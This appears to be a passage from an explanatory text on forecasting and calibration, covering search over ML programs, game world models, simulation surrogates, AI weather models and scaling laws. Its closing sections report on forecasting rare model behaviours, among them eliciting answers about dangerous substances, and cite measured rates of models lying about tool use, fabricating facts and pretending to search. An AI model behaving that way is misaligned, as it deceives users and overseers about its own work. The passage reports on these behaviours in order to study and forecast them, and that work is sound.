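Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which moves each forecast towards the average of the candidates it competes with. Let v be the forecast, e the standard deviation of its error, m the average true value of such candidates, and s the standard deviation of their true values. If both distributions are normal, the corrected forecast is

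m + α(v − m), where α = s²/(s² + e²).

If the candidates are all equally good, s and α are zero, and every corrected forecast equals m. Suppose instead that programs for a task average 80% accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, and forecast errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. Then α = 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2. The highest of ten forecasts will typically be about 87%. The correction lowers it to about 81.4%, which is the accuracy the chosen program will achieve on average. The most accurate of the ten programs will average about 83.1%.

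If all the forecasts are equally reliable, the correction changes the expected score but not which program the agent should choose. It can change the choice when some forecasts are noisier than others. In the same example, suppose program A has a forecast of 87% with an error of 8 points, and program B has a forecast of 85% with an error of 1 point. The corrected forecasts are 80.4% for A and 84% for B, so the agent should choose B.

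The correction depends on accurate estimates of m, s and e. An agent could estimate them from earlier candidates for the same task, but it has few of those at the start of a search. Correcting forecasts is harder for a system trained to receive high ones, because training can create errors that don't appear in past results.

Ko and colleagues' choice of confidence thresholds may be a real example of the curse. They tried three pairs of thresholds for each search method, in three-hour trials with one random seed per task, and kept the best pair. For the method that picks the highest predicted score, the best pair reached an average leaderboard percentile of 52.3. With three new seeds and eight hours to search instead of three, the same thresholds reached only 47.2. Chance differences between seeds could also explain part of this drop.

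### When uncertain candidates deserve a bonus

The Bayesian correction makes an agent more sceptical of uncertain forecasts, but an agent that is still searching may have reason to favour them. Running an overrated program wastes one run and reveals the real score, but an agent that rejects an underrated program never discovers the mistake. Trying uncertain candidates is therefore more useful than their corrected forecasts suggest, as long as the agent can discard the failures.

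One of MLE-World's search methods chooses the candidate with the highest value of

predicted gain + β × (1 − confidence),

where the predicted gain is measured against the best real score so far. Setting β to zero gives a greedy search, which simply takes the highest predicted score. Ko and colleagues compared β = 0 with β = 1 at the stage where the agent improves a working program. After eight hours, the greedy search had an average leaderboard percentile of 38.6, against 45.4 with the bonus.

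This is weak evidence for the bonus. The standard errors were 3.5 and 2.4, so chance could account for the difference. Invalid submissions count as zero, and the greedy search produced a valid submission in 38 of 51 trials, while the search with the bonus did so in 44. Among valid submissions, the averages work out to about 51.8 and 52.6, so nearly all of the difference came from how often the agent produced a valid submission rather than from better programs. A large bonus may also do harm. In three-hour trials with the bonus at every stage, the average percentile was 41.7 for β = 0.5 but 34.8 for β = 2.

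### Accurate world models that lose games

The optimiser's curse can arise even when a forecaster is equally accurate everywhere. Search causes a different problem when it leads to cases that were rare in the forecaster's tests. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies this problem in board and card games. A language model reads a game's rules and writes a program, called a world model, that simulates the game. A planner then chooses moves by searching ahead in this simulation. Developers typically accept a world model if it correctly predicts every move in a sample of randomly played games.

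Aguilar Martín took a small chess-like game and added a rule that if a game reaches 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A world model without the rule was right about more than 98% of the positions that the planner considered. But the planner using this model scored 40.4% against an opponent with the correct rules, counting a draw as half a win, while a planner with the correct rules scored 49.5%.

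The expected harm depends on how likely the test is to miss the missing rule. If the rule decides a fraction r of random games and the test uses N of them, then

expected harm = (loss in win rate) × (1 − r)ᴺ.

With r = 2.5% and N = 40, the test misses the rule about 36% of the time, so the expected harm is about 0.09 × 0.36, or three percentage points. With 200 games, the test would miss it less than 1% of the time. Aguilar Martín also had a language model write 20 world models from rules that left out the extra one. Nine passed the test, and in all nine cases the sample contained no game that the rule had decided. The language model did not work out the missing rule even when given more example games.

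The problem was extreme in Beacon, an artificial game in which players have to infer hidden information. A faulty world model made no mistakes in 8,156 checks on random games, but the planner using it lost every game. The test exposed four mistakes when one of its 2,000 random games was replaced with a game played by a planner that had the correct rules. This gap between test accuracy and playing results did not appear in small games with complete rules, where random play covered the important positions well enough.

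An agent that predicts results before running programs can make a similar check by comparing its forecasts with the results for the programs its search selects. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their held-out programs don't fully reflect the confidence scores seen during a search. Checking only the selected programs would miss good ones that the forecaster underrated, so the agent would also need to run a few rejected programs chosen at random.

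## Surrogates for scientific simulations

Scientists fit surrogates, also called emulators, to runs of a slow simulation. Since the 1980s, statisticians have had methods that also estimate a surrogate's error for every new input. These estimates can be reliable when new inputs resemble the ones already simulated, but a surrogate can be far off without any sign of error when conditions are more extreme than its training data.

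### Gaussian process emulators

Many simulations are deterministic, so running one twice on the same input gives the same output. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) nevertheless models the output as if a random process had generated it, which is a practical way to handle logical uncertainty. *Computer Experiments* (Koehler and Owen, 1996) lists typical targets, including airflow over a wing, burning gases and the safety of a nuclear reactor.

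The usual random process is a Gaussian process, which gives the outputs at any set of inputs a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets the covariance between the outputs at two inputs x and x′. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where σ² is the variance before any runs and ℓ is the length scale. Inputs much closer together than ℓ have similar outputs, and inputs many length scales apart have almost unrelated ones.

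Suppose someone has run the simulation on n inputs and obtained the list of outputs y. Let K be the n × n grid of covariances between those runs, and let k(x) be the list of covariances between a new input x and each run. If the mean before any runs is zero, the emulator's forecast for x is a normal distribution with

- mean: m(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y
- variance: s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the known outputs. The variance is the original variance minus the part that the runs explain.

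Suppose σ² = 1, ℓ = 1 and a single run at x = 0 returned 2. The covariance between the outputs at 0 and 1 is e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61, so the forecast at x = 1 has mean 0.61 × 2 ≈ 1.2 and variance 1 − 0.61² ≈ 0.63. The 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.8, which is not much narrower than with no runs. A second run at x = 2 would cut the variance at x = 1 to 0.35. At x = 0.1, the first run alone gives a variance of only 0.01.

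The variance formula contains the inputs of the runs but not their outputs, so the stated uncertainty depends entirely on the kernel, which assumes that the output is equally smooth everywhere. If a simulated flow switches from smooth to turbulent between two neighbouring runs, the emulator still gives a narrow interval there. Halving the length scale ℓ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the standard deviation at x = 0.1, from 0.10 to 0.20. Users normally estimate ℓ from the runs, and if they treat the estimate as exact, the intervals will tend to be too narrow.

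The emulator's variance also covers only uncertainty about the simulation's output, and the simulation may be wrong about the world. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) adds two further sources of uncertainty, the simulation's unknown parameters and the gap between simulation and reality that remains even with the best parameters. It illustrates the method with data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. In this paper, "calibration" means fitting parameters to observations, not matching probabilities to frequencies. The emulator's own variance is the relevant one when the goal is only to predict the simulation's output.

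### Neural surrogates and three checks

The standard calculation for a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, and it is hard to apply when each output is a whole map of temperatures or pressures. Neural networks handle large training sets and large outputs better. A neural operator, for example, takes one function as input and returns another. Given how easily water passes through each part of a piece of rock, it can predict the water pressure throughout the rock.

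A single network gives one answer with no error estimate. Developers can get a range of answers by training several networks, or by adding random noise inside one network and running it repeatedly. This range may not match the real errors, so they have to check it against runs of the simulation.

One check on a surrogate's stated intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. If 90% intervals have a true coverage of 90%, an estimate of coverage from 100 independent runs has a standard error of three percentage points. Like calibration, correct coverage doesn't make a forecast informative, since giving the same wide interval for every input can achieve it.

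Developers also compare an ensemble's spread with its error. In a calibrated ensemble, the standard deviation of the members should on average match the root-mean-square error of their mean, apart from a small correction for the number of members. A smaller spread means overconfidence. But the averages can match even if the spread is too small in hard cases and too large in easy ones.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines calibration and informativeness in one number. For each possible threshold z, the forecast implies a probability F(z) that the outcome will be at most z. The CRPS adds up the squared errors of these probabilities, as in the Brier score:

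CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS is the absolute error. A forecast of 12 degrees scores 0 if the temperature is 12 and 2 if it is 14. A forecast that gives equal chances to 10 and 14 degrees scores 1 in both cases.

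### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any surrogate's predictions into intervals with guaranteed coverage. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for 90% intervals:

1. Run the simulation on n inputs that played no part in the surrogate's training.
2. Record the surrogate's absolute error on each.
3. Let q be the kth smallest of these errors, where k is 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.
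4. For each new input, state the surrogate's prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration runs, q is the 90th smallest error. If the new case is of the same kind as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true output. The argument doesn't depend on how the surrogate works or how good it is, but a bad surrogate gets wide intervals.

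The method adjusts a surrogate that has already been trained. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) gives this as a reason to use the method where retraining would take a lot of compute, as with surrogates for airflow around cars. However, the calibration runs count as training in the cost test.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 99 runs, the coverage a user gets varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 999 runs, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

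The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails if an engineer calibrates on randomly chosen designs and then asks about the design with the lowest predicted drag, because choosing the lowest prediction tends to select a design whose drag the surrogate underestimates (the optimiser's curse).

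Even when exchangeability holds, coverage is guaranteed only on average over all cases. Suppose 90% of designs have smooth flow and 10% have turbulent flow. Intervals that contain the true output for 99% of the smooth designs and 9% of the turbulent ones have an overall coverage of 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 9% = 90%, yet they miss the true output for 91% of turbulent designs. As with multicalibration, the remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which requires enough simulations of each.

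Intervals of constant width also don't show users which cases are hard. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) addresses this by calibrating the ratio of the actual error to the error the surrogate estimates for each case. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2, a case with an estimated error of 1 gets an interval of ±2, and one with an estimated error of 4 gets ±8. Experiments on flow through porous rock and on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids supported the coverage guarantee.

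When a surrogate predicts a whole field, such as the pressure over a car's surface, coverage can mean several things. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification for Operator Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines it as the expected percentage of the true function that lies within the surrogate's band. A band with 95% coverage in this sense could miss 5,000 of 100,000 points on the car's surface, and those might all be where the pressure is highest. An engineer who cares about peak pressure should calibrate intervals for that quantity.

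*Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) obtained calibrated error bars in a large set of tests on surrogates for physical simulations, even for conditions outside the training data. Only the calibration runs need to be exchangeable with the runs being predicted, so the surrogate can be trained on different conditions. For example, a surrogate trained on slow flows can have valid intervals for fast flows if someone first simulates some fast flows to calibrate it, which requires anticipating those conditions.

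### Weather models trained on past weather

AI weather models are the most heavily used fast replacements for a simulation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside its physics-based ensemble since July 2025. AIFS ENS produces forecasts about ten times faster than the physics-based ensemble and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

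AIFS ENS learns mainly from how the weather developed and partly from a physics model's output, so it is not an emulator of the physics model. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) reports that it was trained on 38 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and eight years of ECMWF's operational analyses. An analysis estimates the state of the atmosphere at one moment by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short-range physics-based forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

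When an AI model predicts the weather better than a physics model does, it must be disagreeing with the physics model, usually in the right direction. If the target were the physics model's output, the physics model would have zero error by definition, and nothing could beat it. The AI model's results therefore show that a forecaster with little compute can compete with a compute-intensive simulation at predicting the world, but not how well it could predict the simulation's output.

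Because the atmosphere is chaotic, ECMWF's physics and AI ensembles each run about 50 forecasts with small variations. ECMWF trained the AI ensemble to minimise a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method and found that the AI ensemble beat the physics ensemble for most variables and forecast lengths up to about two weeks. In operation, the AI ensemble's errors have typically been 5–15% smaller than the physics ensemble's, according to Haiden and Chevallier in *Forecast performance 2025*. For rain and snow, the improvement was about 10%, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning.

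Its probabilities are not as good as its accuracy. Lang and Magnusson report that for many variables in the upper atmosphere, the ensemble's spread is larger than its error, so it is underconfident. They think this is because the ensemble starts from the same varied initial conditions as the physics ensemble, whose errors are larger. A user could correct the spread with a record of past forecasts.

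The AI ensemble also depends on the physics model for its starting point. ECMWF found that the first version of the ensemble performed worse when it started from the output of an upgraded physics model, even though the upgrade was meant to improve forecasts. It therefore fine-tuned a new AI version on data from the upgraded physics model and replaced both models on the same day in May 2026. This is a mild case of distribution shift, which ECMWF could test for in advance because it controlled both systems.

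### Tropical cyclones

Average scores are a weak measure of how well a model forecasts rare events. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested AI ensembles on tropical cyclones, which occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. The ensembles included GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that starts from random noise and refines it over many steps, and its successor FGN, which needs only one step and was trained on the CRPS.

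For each storm, the positions forecast by an ensemble's members were turned into a probability map, which was then checked for how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. In 2025, FGN did better than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast did better for 78%. But both AI models underestimated peak winds, and their ensembles still had calibration errors. Haiden and Chevallier likewise found that ECMWF's AI models had smaller errors than the physics model for a cyclone's position but larger errors for its strength.

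The test included only storms that happened, and left out 12 of the 53 storms in 2025 because too few ensemble members produced a matching cyclone. It therefore doesn't show whether a cyclone forms 30% of the time when 30% of the members predict one. Testing this would require checking days without cyclones as well.

Wind forecasts are weak partly because the training data are too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained WeatherNext Cyclones on the usual global data plus records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its average position error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the physics ensemble and 335 km for GenCast. It also predicted storm strength more accurately than a specialised US physics model, and Alet and colleagues believe its probabilities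 for storm strength are the best calibrated so far. A bias that appears in every forecast may therefore be fairly easy to fix with the right data.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Conditions that have never occurred are harder for surrogates to predict, because there are no data on them. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this in which strong cyclones were removed from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. The researchers trained five copies of each version of the model and tested them on 20 cyclones that reached Category 5, the highest category.

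| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random 25% of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| All tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5 | Much too weak |
| Category 3 to 5 cyclones in one ocean basin | In that basin, much better than with all strong cyclones removed |

The version trained without strong cyclones gave no warning of how strong Hurricane Lee would become in 2023. Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts by running each of the five copies from 51 sets of initial conditions. In every forecast, the central pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals, which corresponds to about Category 3, while the storm's actual pressure fell below 970 (lower pressure means a stronger storm). Running many copies didn't help because they were all trained on the same incomplete data.

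The usual tests would not have exposed the problem either, because this version was about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of strong ones. A check for unfamiliar inputs would also have been of limited use, because in half of the tests the forecasts started while the storm was still weak enough to resemble the training data. The predicted intensity then stopped rising near that of the strongest storms in that data. Conformal intervals calibrated on weaker storms would also fail, since a Category 5 storm is not exchangeable with them.

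The results for single basins are more encouraging. A version trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific could still predict some there, presumably because it had learned from those in other oceans. The training data always included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these work differently and did not help, so similar physics seems to matter more than similar pressure.

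A follow-up paper, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The storm brought an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around the city, where the training data contained nothing above 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and a version of AIFS, still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm.

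Sun and colleagues attribute the successes to "translocation", meaning the models had learned from similar storms of equal or greater strength elsewhere. They found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker storms. Retraining these models without the similar storms would have taken too much compute, so they relied on fine-tuning experiments and an analysis of which regions influenced the forecasts. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the cyclone experiment, but it supports the same conclusion.

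*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ECMWF's main physics model on record heat, cold and wind, and found the physics model consistently better. The sample for 2020 included 162,751 heat records, according to Physics World, though many must come from the same heatwaves. Zhang told the University of Geneva that the AI models behave as if they had "an implicit ceiling" at the extremes in their training data.

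Selecting cases by their outcome makes this result harder to interpret. The AI models in this comparison each gave a single forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, so it will usually be too low on days that turn out to be record-breaking, even if its forecasts are right on average. The physics model simulates one possible outcome instead of averaging over them, which could account for part of its advantage. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem because it compares versions of the same model on the same storms.

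A generative model of rainfall is a partial exception to the pattern. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained StormGen on rainfall in southeast Texas after removing the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave it the beginning of each removed storm and generated 32 continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of these came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak intensity, and the results were no worse for the most severe storms.

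But Tsao and colleagues had also told StormGen to produce an extreme storm. The experiment shows that StormGen can generate realistic storms beyond its training data when instructed to, which FourCastNet could not do for cyclones. It doesn't show that StormGen would assign such a storm the right probability given only the storm's first hours of rain. Tsao and colleagues recommend using the generated storms as scenarios for testing flood defences, but not as additional years of rainfall records.

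## Forecasting large runs and wide deployment from small tests

Surrogates often failed on storms stronger than any in their training data. Developers of large AI models also have to forecast beyond their data, because they can afford many small training runs but only one at full size. They test a model on perhaps a few thousand queries before releasing it to users who will send billions. The best forecasts have predicted a large model's loss to within a fraction of a percent. Forecasts of what the model will do have been much less accurate, and most forecasts of either kind have had no error band.

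### Scaling laws

A language model's loss is its logarithmic score for predicting each next token in text held back from training, so lower is better. Loss usually falls smoothly as the training compute C grows, and a scaling law describes this with a formula such as

L(C) = c + aC^(−b).

Here c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, a sets the size of the rest of the loss, and b sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. A developer trains a series of small models, finds the a, b and c that best fit their losses, and then puts the large run's compute into the formula to predict its loss.

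Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute end with losses of 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5. A formula with a floor of 2 fits these exactly, because the part of the loss above the floor is 2, 1 and 0.5, halving with each tenfold increase in compute. At a million units, 10,000 times the largest small run, that part is 2/64 ≈ 0.03, so the forecast is 2.03. But if chance could have put the third run's loss anywhere from 2.45 to 2.55, the same calculation gives forecasts from 1.84 to 2.20. A 2% error in one small run becomes an 8% or 9% error in the forecast, mostly because it moves the estimated floor. Using more runs narrows this range, but the forecast still depends on the formula holding at scales where nobody has checked it.

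### The Chinchilla law and its error band

The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models and published their results in 2022. Their formula has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The Chinchilla scaling law shows how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. It is named after a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

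Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They recovered the results of 240 runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported that the best model size grows as a power of compute, with an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own 80% interval was about 50 times as wide.

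The cause was a software setting that made the fitting program stop too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had measured uncertainty by refitting the law to many random resamples of their runs. Each refit stopped close to its starting point, so the refits were almost identical, and the interval depended mainly on when the program stopped rather than on the data. The early stop also distorted the law, which implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit implies about 20, in line with Hoffmann's other two methods and with Chinchilla. A later re-analysis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), also found the practical advice robust.

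The corrected fit is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, about 200 times Chinchilla's compute, this formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.032 + 0.028 ≈ 1.88. Nearly all of that is the floor E, which has a standard error of 0.03, so a rough 95% band runs from 1.82 to 1.94. The formula's original parameters give 1.79, which is outside the band. The formula gives 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the expected improvement from the extra compute is only about 0.1, less than the width of the band.

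Even this band may be too narrow, because very different curves can fit the small runs almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published series of training runs, then searched for other curves that fitted each series at least as well. At 300 times the largest run's compute, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series, in the compute they predicted was needed to reach a given loss.

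Part of this spread came from poor fitting, since the standard procedure's error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better fitting doesn't always solve the problem, because on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer an algorithm that finds the range of forecasts from all near-optimal curves. That range has no probability attached, so a developer can't read it as a 90% interval. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many leave out details needed to reproduce their fits.

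### Loss forecasts fixed in advance

The studies above fitted curves to finished runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code, made shortly after training began and without using any partial results. OpenAI based its forecasts for GPT-4 on models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. The report's chart shows the result very close to the curve but has no error band, and none is given elsewhere in the report. OpenAI published the forecast together with the result, so outsiders can't check when it was made.

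Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, has since registered such forecasts before its runs. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters came within 0.2% of its final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, announced that a second large run had finished with a lower loss than the 2.252 Marin had registered. A lower loss is welcome to a developer, but it still counts as an error in the forecast.

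By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 1% change in Chinchilla's loss corresponds to about a factor of two in compute, and a 0.2% change to about 15%. Marin's first forecast was therefore accurate even in terms of compute. However, Marin's runs were one of the four series that Mlodozeniec and Frei studied, and other curves that fitted those runs well gave very different forecasts, so we can't tell from one accurate forecast how much of its accuracy came from a good method and how much from a lucky choice of curve.

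### From loss to task scores

Users care about what a model can do, but task scores are harder to forecast than loss, partly because many tasks give no credit for a nearly correct answer. If an answer has ten tokens and all must be right, a model that gets each one right 70% of the time succeeds on 2.8% of questions (0.7¹⁰). At 80% per token it succeeds on 11%, and at 90% on 35%. As per-token accuracy rises steadily, the score stays near zero and then climbs quickly. The same pattern appeared in Marin's smaller models, whose benchmark scores stayed near chance while the probabilities they assigned to correct answers improved smoothly.

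*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further problem with forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model gives to wrong options. A larger model might raise the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% and that of one wrong answer from 8% to 25%. Its loss on the right answer improves, but it now picks the wrong option. A developer therefore has to forecast every option's probability to forecast the score.

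Task scores are also more affected by chance than loss is, because loss averages over a huge number of tokens. The coding test HumanEval has only 164 problems. If a model had an independent 50% chance of solving each one, its score would have a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, can therefore get different scores without differing in ability. Training several copies of each small model would reveal this noise, but it would multiply the compute needed for the forecast.

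OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's HumanEval results avoided some of these difficulties. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more smoothly than the pass rate itself. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered the forecasts before training ended, using only information from before the run. OpenAI's report shows an accurate forecast for one group and describes the others as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

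A trend can also reverse, as it did on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4, but GPT-4 did very well.

Later studies suggest that only a minority of trends are reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed existing data on how task scores change with loss. After a suitable transformation, the scores closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely. Because the study analysed past results, it measures how often a simple curve fits, not how often forecasts succeed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites more encouraging evidence that loss tracks ability well as long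 as the training data stay the same. That condition is hard for developers to meet because they usually train new models on new data.

Because trends vary, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to make the forecast rather than using a fixed formula. Marin forecasts in two steps. It uses compute to predict the probability of correct answers, then uses that probability to predict the score, drawing on results from other developers' models for the second step. An error in either step carries through to the final forecast.

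Once a new model exists, a few of its benchmark scores can greatly improve forecasts of the others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted models' benchmark scores from older models' results and a few of each new model's own scores. For eight models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, the median error was 6 to 12 points with one known score and 0.5 to 4 points with ten. The test was retrospective, though each prediction used only models released earlier. Like the short pilot runs that helped forecast machine-learning experiments, this approach runs a small part of the target computation to avoid running the rest.

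### Predictors that state their uncertainty

A learning curve shows how a model's performance changes during training. Forecasting the end of the curve lets a developer stop a poor run early. Bayesian methods begin with a prior over possible curves and give more weight to those that match the part seen so far. Their forecast is a distribution, so people can test its calibration.

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) extrapolates scaling laws with a prior-data fitted network, a transformer trained on artificial data. Its developers draw many curves from a prior, hide the later part of each, and train the network to give probabilities for the hidden part. The trained network can then produce a Bayesian forecast for a real curve in a single pass, with no new fitting.

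This kind of training rewards good calibration on curves from the prior. The network's calibration on real models depends on how closely their curves resemble the artificial ones. If the prior contains no curves that reverse direction, the network will be confidently wrong about tasks like Hindsight Neglect.

### Rare behaviour across many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk that a behaviour absent from a small test will appear after release. They measure each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour, rather than recording only whether the query succeeded. They then base the estimate on the queries with the highest p.

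They then use extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape and apply it to the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. The steps are:

1. Measure p for each test query and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores. Among 1,000 queries, the highest marks roughly the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest the top 1 in 100.
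3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare they are.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

A straight line in these units means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. If the factor is one half, the forecast might look like this:

| Number of queries | −ln p of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
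|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

The first two rows come from the test, and the last two come from extending the line. Testing 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have found nothing.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with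 34% for the Gumbel method.

The difference was larger for a related quantity, the share of queries likely to produce the behaviour. On average, the Gumbel method was off by about 0.8 powers of ten and the simpler method by between 3 and 4, so ordinary queries evidently provide little information about the most dangerous ones.

These forecasts were made without seeing the larger sample, but the "deployment" they predicted was a second batch of machine-written queries from the same source, at most 1,000 times larger than the test, rather than a real release. Real users' queries differ from test queries, and attackers adapt. The method also gives a single number with no measure of uncertainty, although it is based on ten data points. Like the estimates based on a model's internal scores, it can miss a behaviour that depends on a secret trigger.

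### Behaviour rates before a real release

OpenAI has tested forecasts of a model's misbehaviour against real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed the earlier model's last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about the use of tools. The rate of misbehaviour in the replacements was the forecast for the rate after release. This is a form of sampling, because every forecast requires running the new model, though on far fewer conversations than it will have with users.

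Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the forecasts pre-registered, but only the March set preceded the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

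The table shows some of the April forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of calculator hacking (using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search) was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, which better engineering could reduce. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

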